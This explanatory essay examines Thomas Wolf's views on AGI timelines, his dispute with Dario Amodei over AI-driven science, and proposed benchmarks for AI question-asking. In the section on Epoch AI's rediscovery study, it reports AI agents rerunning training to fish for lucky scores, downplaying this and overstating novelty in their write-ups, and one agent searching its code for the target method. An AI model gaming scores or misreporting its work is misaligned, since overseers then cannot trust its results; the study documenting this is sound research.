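# Thomas Wolf on AGI Timelines and the Limits of Scaling Language Models

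## Who Thomas Wolf is and what he has said about AGI timelines, 2023 to 2026

Thomas Wolf is a French entrepreneur and former physicist who co-founded Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download. He earned a doctorate in statistical and quantum physics at Sorbonne University and later worked as a patent attorney, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Thomas Wolf*. He started Hugging Face with Clément Delangue and Julien Chaumond in 2016. He was still its chief science officer in July 2026, when Medina (2026) profiled him in *¿Quién es Thomas Wolf?* for a Mexican news site.

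Wolf is known in the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, mainly for one essay from March 2025. In it, he argued that the language models of the day would not bring the rush of scientific discoveries that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had forecast. The essay alone is not enough to conclude that Wolf expects AGI to be far off, because he has rarely given dates and his remarks between 2023 and 2026 address several different questions.

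### From a chatbot game to a library of models

Hugging Face began as a game company with a chatbot app for teenagers. In an April 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, Wolf said the team first realized how strong its methods were in 2017, when its model won a competition at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, by a wide margin. The company then started giving its code away. It became known for Transformers, a free library that lets programmers load and run published AI models without rebuilding each one. Users adopted it within weeks, and the founders dropped the game. By the time of the interview, the company's site held about 200,000 models, datasets and demos.

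Wolf also contributed to BLOOM, a large language model, according to his RAISE Summit speaker biography, *Thomas Wolf*. BLOOM came out of BigScience, an open research project involving thousands of researchers from around the world.

He valued openness before the company existed. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the “App Store” for Robots*, a podcast interview from late summer 2025, he recalled studying superconductors and having to find the theory he needed in Soviet journals, some of it still in Russian. Later he tried to reproduce a paper from the AI lab DeepMind and failed because, he said, researchers publish their results but not the tricks they used to get them.

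Hugging Face also has a business interest in open models, meaning models that outsiders can download, inspect and run themselves. It earns money from people who use them by selling enterprise plans, storage and computing services for running models, as the menu on Wolf's profile page, Hugging Face's *Thomas Wolf*, shows. In the Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI*, a Hugging Face employee put the company's valuation at $4.5 billion and said it had just had a profitable quarter. Wolf openly described the link in the Sequoia Capital interview, saying that if Hugging Face teaches people to train great models, they bring those models to its site, and the company has more to offer. Many of the contributors are now Chinese, and Stan (2026) reported in August, in *Hugging Face CEO*, that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the site.

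So the future Wolf warns against, in which a few closed companies dominate AI, would also be bad for his business. His doubts about AI scientists are harder to attribute to commercial interest. Hugging Face may benefit when closed labs' grand claims are questioned, but it depends on enthusiasm for language models as much as those labs do.

### How the models learn, and what would count as AGI

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with typically billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts by having the network predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The adjustments reduce a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability.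 The penalty is about 1.39 if the network gave the right word a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. Developers repeat this process over trillions of words, and the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning to lower the penalty.

A network with only this training has learned to continue text, not to answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed (such as a correct proof or an answer people like), and the algorithm makes similar attempts more likely.

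Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, described the recipe more bluntly in the Laude Institute's *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a set of interviews recorded beside that year's conference. She said developers first use the whole internet, then as many exam problems as people can write. When those run out, they turn to reinforcement learning, which she sees as essentially a way to get the AI to generate more data. She worries that all of this stays close to what people have already written down, while the cure for cancer is not written down anywhere. A similar worry led Wolf to write his 2025 essay.

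Scaling means improving models with more computing power, data and parameters while keeping the basic method the same. Someone who thinks scaling is enough to reach AGI can extend a trend line to predict the year. That approach doesn't work for someone who thinks an ingredient is missing, because the date then depends on when a researcher finds it, which could be next month or decades away.

The definition of AGI matters just as much. Barfield (2025), in the news agency report *Startups and academics clash*, defined AGI as "human-or-better intelligence". According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft defined it as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A company could meet that definition with a very good office assistant. Even people with short timelines think that current systems don't meet a stricter definition. The podcaster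 Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, by 2030. Yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

Wolf rarely defines AGI. The standard he set in 2025 was instead a discovery on the level of special relativity, and he estimated that humanity makes only one or two of those a year. Almost no one who does intellectual work for a living would meet that standard. An AI could therefore match people at most intellectual work, and so count as AGI on the ordinary definition, without disproving his claim. This is the main reason to be careful about inferring a timeline from his doubts.

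### What he said, year by year

Wolf gives no year for AGI in the interviews described here or in the essay, but he does give rough timeframes for products and one important condition.

The April 2023 interview took place at a summit in San Francisco, two days after Hugging Face released HuggingChat, an open alternative to ChatGPT. When the host asked what the next big thing would be, Wolf said he expected single models to handle text, images and perhaps sound, which mostly required separate systems at the time. He also told the World Economic Forum that "in a few years" more or less every interactive object would understand what its user wanted, starting with the GPS and the computer. When the host pressed him on timing, he said the technology was "almost ready today" and agreed that it could come at any time.

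That forecast is optimistic and has a rough date, but it is about satellite navigation that understands plain speech. He was more measured about science. He thought AI could speed up health research, and that good predictive models could reduce the computing needed for the fluid dynamics calculations used in climate work. In both cases AI speeds up an existing line of research, and he described its role in science the same way two years later.

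Two other remarks from that day make his later scepticism look less like a change of heart. He said people in the field "believe a bit the hype", which did not always match how well a model performed in a given application, and that he was spending the month on better ways to compare models. He also said he was "quite worried" about the concentration of power in AI.

Wolf discussed power over AI again on 29 October 2024, when he appeared on the TED AI Show. The episode, listed as Metacast's *How open-source AI will reshape power dynamics in tech* (2024), was about Hugging Face's turn to open source and its effect on who controls AI. Two weeks later at Web Summit, a large technology conference, he defended open models against the charge that they help wrongdoers. He said in a panel discussion covered by S&P Global (2024) that closed models had produced all the deepfakes and fake news made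 with AI. This sweeping claim is about the present and has no date or condition attached, and Wolf has a stake in whether it is true.

In his other Web Summit remark, Wolf predicted that small language models would drive new growth in robotics "in the months ahead", in the words of SiliconANGLE (2024), because robots have to react quickly and small models respond with less delay. This is about the shortest horizon of any prediction in the record, and it seems to have held up, at least by Hugging Face's own count. By late summer 2025, Wolf put the community around LeRobot, the company's robotics software, at 6,000 to 10,000 people and growing exponentially. He was hardly a neutral forecaster, since Hugging Face had begun working on robotics before he made the prediction.

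Wolf published his essay *The Einstein AI model* in the spring of 2025, when bold claims about AI were common. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that AGI was "coming into view", and Barfield reported that many researchers regarded such talk as marketing. In the essay, Wolf disputed Amodei's forecast that AI would compress a century of discoveries into 5 to 10 years. He called much of it wishful thinking and predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" instead.

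In the same sentence, he added in brackets "if we just continue on current trends". With that condition, he was claiming that training and testing models the way developers did in early 2025 would not produce scientific revolutions inside Amodei's window. He set no lower limit on how soon such revolutions could come if developers changed their methods. Near the end, he wrote that models would not deliver them "yet", and not until someone found a way to reward models for questioning what they had learned. Wolf did not predict when that would happen or whether it would work, so readers cannot get a date from his argument without guessing both.

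The essay contains one hopeful forecast. Wolf was "quite convinced" that AI would soon produce at least one formal mathematical proof more elegant than the best human work. "Soon" is vague, but he attached no conditions to the forecast.

He kept to this position for the rest of 2025. In May he told a conference audience that it was getting harder to tell which company was ahead (Nolan, 2025), and in June he repeated the essay's argument to Fortune (2025). The late-summer interview with Sequoia Capital is more useful on timing, because the hosts kept asking him about the future. When they asked when robotics would have its ChatGPT moment, he said he was looking for that himself and talked about which kind of buyer might come first. Asked what share of robots would be humanoid in ten years, he described the mix he would love to see. They also asked whether an inflection point in scientific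 discovery was coming. He replied that people sometimes "overestimate what's happening" and that language models were "right now" still extremely bad at asking the right question.

So he had three chances to give a date and didn't give one. This looks more like habit than evasion, and it fits with thinking that an ingredient is missing. He was more positive about specialised models for science, saying in the same conversation that many were already superhuman in a way, because they could predict things, or detect kinds of radiation, that no person can.

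In 2026 his public remarks moved on to other subjects. In February he wrote a thread about software that machines mostly write and read, and in June a post about open models in "the AGI age". At MACHINA 2026, where he shared a stage with Laura Modiano of OpenAI, he said robotics was "not yet a game of I need the largest data center", according to the profile of him accompanying the Laude Institute transcript. He again gave no date for when that might change. Medina described his current interest as building AI systems that can help generate new scientific knowledge. He had found this ability missing in 2025, but he presumably thinks it is possible, since he is working on it.

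These statements don't show Wolf changing his timeline for AGI, because he had not set a date. He said in 2023 that the technology was almost ready, was sceptical in 2025, and by 2026 was talking about an AGI age like the rest of the industry, but the quotations are about different things. The first is about gadgets that understand speech, and the second is about discoveries on the scale of relativity. "The AGI age" specifies no year, and someone can use the phrase while still believing that AGI will be a poor substitute for Einstein. The visible change is in his subject, which moved from products and market power to science, and then to software and to building the scientific systems himself.

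This also makes him hard to grade. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that professional forecasters, the public and most AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd could make this comparison because those people had given numbers, which Wolf had not. On AI doing science, Wolf came closest when he said he expected the elegant proof "soon", and in that case he was predicting that AI would succeed.

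## Wolf's argument against near-term AI breakthroughs, and Dario Amodei's case for them

Wolf's 2025 essay was a reply to Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. Amodei described what might go right after what he calls "powerful AI" arrives (he dislikes the term AGI). He pictured a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks and to run laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

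Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and then put the question of dates aside. His forecast of 5 to 10 years starts when powerful AI arrives, so even on his earliest date, that period would end between 2031 and 2036.

### Why Amodei expects faster biology

Amodei's case starts from his estimate that biology gets about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often with many more talented, creative researchers. He gets his figure of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years from that tenfold increase.

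Amodei argues that a shortage of talent holds biology back, because the same few people make these discoveries again and again, which suggests skill rather than luck. He adds that many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier, and that they often came from scrappy side projects rather than big-budget ones. Most also don't depend on one another, so he thinks a large population of AI biologists could pursue many at once.

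Amodei concedes to sceptics that cells grow at their own speed, animal experiments can take months and human trials often take years. He also grants that good data are scarce and that laws and institutions change slowly. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. But he spends little time on whether a language model can become the kind of researcher he describes. He assumes that something like today's models will, and asks what would follow.

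Wolf attacks that assumption, but he summarizes the forecast loosely. He wrote of a "country of Einsteins", while Amodei wrote "geniuses", and he described the forecast as all the scientific discoveries of the 21st century arriving within 5 to 10 years. Amodei gives that timescale for biology and medicine and extends it to neuroscience. He doesn't extend it to physics, and he remarks that superintelligent particle physicists might not do much better than today's without more data. Einstein is a much harder standard to meet than a very good biologist, and Wolf takes two of his three main examples from physics and astronomy.

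### From the good student to the yes-man

Wolf begins with his own education. He got top marks at school, went to a leading French engineering school and won a place at MIT for a doctorate. He could tell where a teacher was heading and predict the exam questions. But when he started research, he found he was mediocre at it. He couldn't come up with ideas that weren't already in books, apart from minor variations on known theories, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He suspects that being so good at school was part of the reason he was no Einstein.

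From this he concludes that a genius isn't just a top student with more of the same ability. Copernicus proposed that the earth was not at the centre, which contradicted what Wolf calls his entire training dataset. Einstein built special relativity on the assumption that light has the same speed for every observer, which still defies common sense. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed editing genes with CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Wolf says each of them asked a question that others hadn't thought of or hadn't dared to ask.

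In Wolf's analogy, language models are the top students. Developers test them on hard exams with known answers and train them to be helpful, so they improve at the things Wolf was good at as a student. He wrote that they hold nearly all of humanity's knowledge but had never produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. He called what they mostly do "manifold filling". A manifold is, roughly, a smooth surface that can have any number of dimensions. If known facts are points on such a surface, a model fills the gaps between them but never leaves the surface. Wolf's phrase "yes-men on servers" refers to this limit.

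Many people had offered Wolf move 37 as a counterexample. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the move in 2016, in the second game of a match it won against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and commentators at first took it for a mistake. Wolf replies that AlphaGo gave a superb answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go, and that the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be inventing the game.

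Wolf applied the same standard to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which Amodei cites as evidence for his case. According to Newcomer's *Novelty and Discovery* (2025), Wolf said at a conference in June 2025 that AlphaFold explores the possibilities without "inventing a new way to play". Bonnie Kruft of Microsoft, who appeared with him, was more hopeful, saying that models able to process very large datasets would let scientists look for new patterns instead of finding the same molecules as always.

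Wolf told Fortune that models fall short because they try to predict the most likely thing, while in discovery and art people want the most interesting one (Nolan, *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'*, 2025). He also said that the hard part of science is asking the question, and that the answer is often "quite obvious" afterwards. In September he said on an MIT Sloan podcast that AI is very good at exploring around the status quo and extremely bad at challenging it, according to a summary by State of AI (*Challenging the Average With Open-Source AI*, 2025).

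In an October interview with CNBC, Wolf also blamed chatbots' habit of agreeing with users. In the version of the interview carried by Newsio's *Why current AI models won't make scientific breakthroughs* (2025), he said a scientist is looking for something "surprisingly unlikely" that is nevertheless true. He expected current models to serve as a "co-pilot for a scientist", helping to generate ideas.

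### Problems with the history

Some of Wolf's examples are misleading. Einstein failed the entrance exam for ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, in 1895, but he was 16, about two years younger than the usual applicant. He did very well in mathematics and physics but fell short in the general subjects. That makes him a poor example of a genius who struggled at school. Plenty of others didn't struggle at all, including Marie Curie, who came first in her physics degree exams.

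The CRISPR example has a bigger problem, because Wolf misdates the discovery of what CRISPR does. He says that it had been considered an immune system since the 1980s, and that 25 years passed before anyone proposed editing genes with it. But the Japanese researchers who noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987 didn't know what they were for. Biologists proposed the immune function in 2005 and confirmed it by experiment in 2007, and Doudna and Charpentier published their key paper in 2012. So the gap between understanding CRISPR and repurposing it was about five years. Biologists were also already editing genes with clumsier tools, so CRISPR was a much better answer to the old question of how to cut DNA at a chosen place.

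Amodei tells the story in nearly the same way, as evidence that smarter people would have made the discovery sooner, so the correction weakens his argument too. Researchers spent much of the delay finding out what the sequences did, partly through slow work with living bacteria, which he admits intelligence can speed up only so far.

Copernicus's idea was already in the texts he learned from, his equivalent of training data. Aristarchus of Samos had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, and Copernicus cited ancient writers who thought the earth moved. His achievement was to take an old, unpopular idea seriously and work out the mathematics.

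### Having an unlikely idea and knowing it is good

The case of Copernicus points to a problem in Wolf's argument, which treats two claims as one. The first is that language models can't produce unlikely ideas, and the second is that they can't recognise which unlikely ideas are good. The first claim is much weaker.

The software that runs a model usually draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so it doesn't always pick the most likely one. A sequence of likely words can also express an unlikely idea. For example, if someone asks a model for ten ways the textbooks could be wrong about gravity, a defence of Newton is not the most likely reply.

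Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a model asked to explain a puzzling result proposes the right radical idea 2% of the time. The chance of getting it at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, in 50 samples, and about 98% in 200. Generating 200 samples takes little compute, but somebody then has to find a handful of good ideas among nearly 200 bad ones.

Suppose a judge, human or machine, accepts 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, which would be impressive for radical science. If 20 of 1,000 samples are good, the judge passes 18 good ideas and 98 bad ones, so about five in six of the ideas that reach the laboratory are wrong. If each takes a year to test, the model saves little time. If the judge accepted only 1% of bad ideas, nearly two-thirds of those it passed would be good.

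*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on how models produce discoveries. It builds on a theory that models make things up partly because some facts occur only once in their training data. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA that would produce a given activity. Models whose data had a higher share of these one-off facts consistently made more discoveries. The tendency to invent false facts may therefore also help models find new true ones, which makes it more important to tell the two apart.

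Wolf's remark about the most likely word describes only the first stage of training. In later reinforcement learning, an idea that appears in just 2% of samples but earns the reward becomes more common with each round. AlphaGo learned partly this way. DeepMind estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000, yet the program found the move and rated it highly.

But training can only reward ideas that appear in the model's samples, and it needs a way to score them. Go has a winner and a computer can check a formal proof, but nobody can score "what if time isn't the same for everyone?" on the day someone asks it. When developers use people's approval as the score instead, they risk getting the flattery that Wolf complained about to CNBC. The yes-man behavior he described probably comes more from that choice of reward than from next-word prediction.

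### Zahavy's more precise version

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on its theorem-proving system AlphaProof, makes a more exact case for the doubt in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). The paper uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result that must be true. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction guesses what would explain a surprising result. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction, but that their structure prevents the abductive "jump" to new axioms.

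His test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory had almost no visible errors. Experiments had confirmed, to about one part in a billion, that an object's weight is proportional to its inertia, which is why everything falls at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce, and so no reason to look for a new theory. Einstein instead imagined a person in free fall, who would feel no gravity, and came to treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent. Zahavy thinks Einstein drew on a bodily sense of falling, and that AI will need simulated worlds in which it can act before it can do the same.

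Zahavy improves on Wolf's argument by identifying where the training signal runs out. He also concedes more than Wolf does. He thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. He also thinks an AI could notice the conflict that special relativity resolved, between Maxwell's equations for light and Newton's absolute time, though noticing it is easier than choosing the right axioms to fix it.

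Zahavy's account of the history also counts against Wolf's remark that answers are often obvious once someone has asked the question. Einstein had his question in 1907. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations by 1913 but rejected them by mistake, and Einstein didn't finish until November 1915.

The claim about bodies is more doubtful. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) replies that physical experience may be enough for a jump but isn't always necessary. It cites another critic, Farmer, who proposed an exception for discoveries that consist of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested the narrower question of whether a model can drop its default answer when the stated conditions rule it out. Several models could, but the experimenters supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein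 had to find his own. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, now that laboratory work has confirmed selected predictions from Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates hypotheses.

Even if Zahavy is right about gravity, his argument is weaker against Amodei's forecast, which is about biology, because biologists have plenty of surprising results to explain.

### A direct reply to Wolf

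The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz answered Wolf the same month in *AI 107 The Misplaced Hype Machine*. He treated the essay as another version of a familiar argument that science won't speed up much because it needs something models lack. Usually that is physical experiments or regulatory approval, but here it was unique insight. Mowshowitz granted that models are relatively weak at this. But he pointed out that even the best scientists spend most of their time on other things, so if AI does those things, people have more time for insight.

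In the same post, Mowshowitz relayed a guess by the mathematician Daniel Litt that about 90% of mathematical research consists of combining existing theorems. If AI took over the work that fills 90% of a researcher's hours, and the other 10% never had to wait for anything, the researcher could do ten times as much of the remaining work. That is the speed-up Amodei needs, and it wouldn't require an AI Einstein. Biologists have to wait for cells, mice and patients, so their gain would be smaller. Still, the co-pilot Wolf expects could deliver a good part of what Amodei forecasts.

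Mowshowitz also explained Wolf's disappointing start in research differently. He guessed that Wolf had been capable of great work, but that school had trained him to predict what the teacher wanted. Models predict what the user wants for much the same reason, and developers could train them differently. He wrote that in a few years Stanford graduate students would train models this way in a weekend if nobody had done it first.

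Developers can penalise flattery, but a model that disagrees more often won't necessarily be right more often, since most contrarians are wrong. The hard part is finding a reward for good questions, which Wolf had already said someone would need to do. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf just challenged Anthropic CEO's vision* presented the dispute as one between believers in scaling and people who see fundamental limits in how the systems are designed. The second description fits Zahavy better than Wolf, who mostly blames the incentives and the tests.

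### Where the two sides part

Despite his line about yes-men, Wolf says he shares Amodei's view that rare discoveries account for most scientific progress, but the two have different discoveries in mind. Wolf means paradigm shifts. Amodei's list includes a few conceptual insights, such as the germ theory of disease, but it consists mostly of tools, and a cheaper way to read DNA doesn't change how scientists understand the world. If better tools are enough, biology could move very fast without any paradigm shifts. Wolf would then be right that current AI won't produce an Einstein but wrong about the compressed century. His essay doesn't address this possibility.

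They also disagree about whether asking questions is a separate skill. For Amodei it seems to come with intelligence, since his powerful AI invents new methods as part of being a better biologist than any human. Wolf thinks a person or a model can keep getting better at answers without getting better at questions, and his main evidence is his own career. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) similarly says that in physics, formulating the question is often the discovery itself. It also stresses stubbornness. Einstein worked on relativity for a decade, and Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller went against expectations for years before discovering a new family of superconductors. Language models, by contrast, learn to move towards the centre when a field disagrees.

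Asking questions and answering them are not entirely separate skills, however. Anyone who solves a hard problem asks many smaller questions along the way, and a model trained on hard problems gets practice at this. Neither essay can show whether that practice would teach a model to ask the kind of question Wolf has in mind.

Mowshowitz expects more training to produce the missing skill fairly soon. Wolf thinks it could if developers find the right incentive, while Zahavy thinks models need a simulated world as well as text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests training models towards rare ideas and giving them persistent "obsessions". All of these proposals still need a way to tell a fruitful obsession from a useless one. That should be easier in a field where an experiment can settle the matter in a week. Einstein, by contrast, published his equations for gravity in 1915, and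 astronomers didn't measure the bending of starlight by the sun until 1919.

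## How to measure whether an AI can ask new questions

Wolf thinks the usual benchmarks can't show whether a model has become better at asking questions. His essay singled out Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, which were new at the time and famous for their difficulty. Both consist of questions whose authors already know the answers.

### Exams with an answer key

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has about 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to ancient languages, each with a multiple-choice or short answer that a computer can check. The organisers removed questions that existing models could answer, which is partly why the best models scored below 10% at first. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, has several hundred original problems written by mathematicians in four tiers of difficulty, each with an answer a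 program can verify.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 88% on the fourth and hardest, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. At the start of that year, an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, had scored below 10% on the hardest tier. This is rapid progress, but it doesn't count against Wolf, who had compared language models to straight-A students. Epoch AI has since collected mathematical problems that nobody has solved, which have no answer key but are still chosen by mathematicians.

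Two months after the essay, Wolf told a conference in London that the older academic tests were mostly saturated, meaning that the top models all scored about the same. Nolan reported that Wolf wanted the field to rely instead on tests of agency (whether a model can carry out tasks) and tests tailored to each use. Hugging Face was already working on tailored tests with a program called YourBench. A user gives it a few documents, and it generates a benchmark from them, which helps a company choose a model for that kind of work. Neither kind of test measures whether a model can ask new questions, because someone else sets the task in a test of agency and YourBench generates the questions in its benchmarks.

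### Four abilities a tester could look for

In the essay, Wolf suggested that a better benchmark might measure whether a scientific model can challenge what it learned in training, take "bold counterfactual approaches", make general proposals from tiny hints, and ask non-obvious questions that lead to new research. Some press reports replaced "counterfactual" with "counterintuitive", which changes the meaning. A counterfactual approach starts from an assumption that contradicts what people believe and works out the consequences, while a counterintuitive one may only sound odd.

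Wolf didn't say how to score any of these, but a tester could look for evidence of each. To see whether a model can challenge what it learned in training, the tester could give it 100 textbook claims, including ten that later research overturned, and ask which are wrong and why. False alarms have to count against the model, because a model that called every claim wrong would find all ten.

To test for counterfactual approaches, the tester could pick a problem that hasn't been solved under the standard assumptions and see whether the model drops one of them without prompting. The model would then have to derive the consequences correctly and name an observation that could prove the new assumption wrong. To test for general proposals from tiny hints, the tester could release clues one at a time and record how many it takes for the model to state a rule that also predicts cases it hasn't seen.

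Non-obvious questions are the hardest to score. A tester could seal a model's questions and check years later whether researchers had taken them up. Scientists in the field would have to list their own questions on the same day, so that the tester could discard any of the model's questions that were already circulating among researchers.

### Freezing a model's knowledge

In a postscript, Wolf sketched a test that could cover several of these abilities at once. Researchers would take a recent discovery that a model should not know about yet, "a modern equivalent of special relativity", and check whether the model starts asking the right questions without having seen the answer or the concepts behind it. He admitted that this was difficult, since most models train on nearly everything people have written, and called it an open question.

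Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a historical version in which, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, he would train a model only on knowledge from before 1905, give it the puzzling experimental results of the time and see whether it came up with special relativity. He said current systems "clearly can't". Hassabis wants to judge AGI by this test, so his standard is far stricter than the usual definition and close to the one Wolf set for science. Unlike Wolf, he also predicts when human-level AI will arrive, around 2030, plus or minus a year.

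A hobbyist has already run a version of the test, according to Mentat, but it is hard to run well, partly because old text is scarce. Researchers in Zurich and elsewhere trained a set of models called Ranke-4B from scratch on text written before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913. They trained each model on about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen3, the modern model family whose design they borrowed, was trained on 36 trillion, or 450 times as many. A model with so little training may fail to discover relativity because it can barely reason.

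Later knowledge also leaks into the training data. A book from 1890 may be included in a 1990 edition with a modern preface, or a library catalogue may misdate a text. Even a clean cutoff can be too late. By 1913, special relativity was eight years old and Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so the training text of a model with that cutoff could already contain the "jump" Zahavy wrote about.

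The prompt can give away the answer too. Physicists in 1905 had many unexplained results, and part of Einstein's achievement was seeing which ones mattered. A tester who knows what he discovered will tend to pick those results for the prompt. Pointing to one problem out of 1,000 gives a model about 10 bits of information, as much as the answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A fairer prompt would also include the unexplained results that led nowhere.

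Then someone has to score the questions. A tester who uses a historical cutoff doesn't have to wait, but may give credit only for the question that history happened to follow and miss others that were as good. Using a recent cutoff can mean waiting years, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the question's quality. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether the James Webb Space Telescope had confirmed predictions about a planet's atmosphere, which nobody could begin to answer until the telescope had launched.

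### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI has run something close to Wolf's test on a discovery from 2026. It asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the agents had never seen (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the human method, SDPO. Reinforcement learning usually gives a model a single score for each attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program, so the model can learn why it failed.

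The agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to beat a strong existing method with 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. In Owen's full study, Fable 5 reached 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

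Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs to raise their scores by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both agents played this down and exaggerated how new their methods were. Anyone who scored the agents' discoveries by these write-ups would have been badly misled.

Newer models released during the study had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and it searched the code it had been given for the name SDPO. The study therefore ended up demonstrating leakage, but it also showed that a low score doesn't prove a lack of ideas, because models that had apparently learned the answer in training still couldn't match the original result.

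Of Wolf's four abilities, the study comes closest to measuring bold approaches, because an agent had to depart from standard methods to do well. But it covers only one discovery, and the agents didn't have to find the question. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* didn't have to find one either, since theirs came from an unpublished paper. In an August 2026 experiment by the company Prime Intellect, agents without internet access chose their own experiments on an AI research task, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

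Models do much better when the problem is fixed and the skill is choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight AI research tasks. The model under test decided what to try, and a separate AI, the same for every model, wrote the code, so that good programming couldn't hide poor judgement. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task, meaning that it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste but doesn't test it. Drawing conclusions from a few experiments somewhat resembles working from tiny hints, which is on Wolf's list, but TasteVal doesn't test the other abilities he names.

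### Telling good proposals from bad ones

A model that can generate 200 radical ideas must also be able to pick the few that deserve a year in the laboratory. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, all cases where the researchers felt strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points. A model sees both proposals and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

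Fable 5 did best, with 60%. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the uncertainty is about 10 points either way, so its result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Its score was higher, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different problems. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance at 77% by drawing one other researcher's score for each proposal and checking which was higher. On the 50 pairs where the same other researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

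Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of how well an AI carries out tasks.

TASTE tests whether a model can recognise a promising direction, an ability it would need to ask Wolf's non-obvious questions. But the right answer is whatever experienced researchers agree on, so a model that spotted something they had all missed would lose a point.

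### Counting good questions

Suppose a company announces that its model has asked 40 research questions that experts rate as good, but doesn't mention that the model asked 2,000 in total, which makes the 40 less impressive. (All the numbers here are invented.) The company then compares the model's questions with 50 written by researchers in the field and 2,000 generated by a simple program, which inserts randomly chosen papers into the template "does the result of paper X hold up?"

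| Source | Questions asked | Rated good | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Random templates | 2,000 | 36 | 1.8% |
| Researchers | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The model has four times as many good questions as the researchers, but its success rate is a tenth of theirs. It beats the random program by only four good questions, and chance alone would often produce a gap of eight or nine. If an expert needs ten minutes to assess each question, they would need over eight hours to find one good question in the model's list and 50 minutes to find one in the researchers'.

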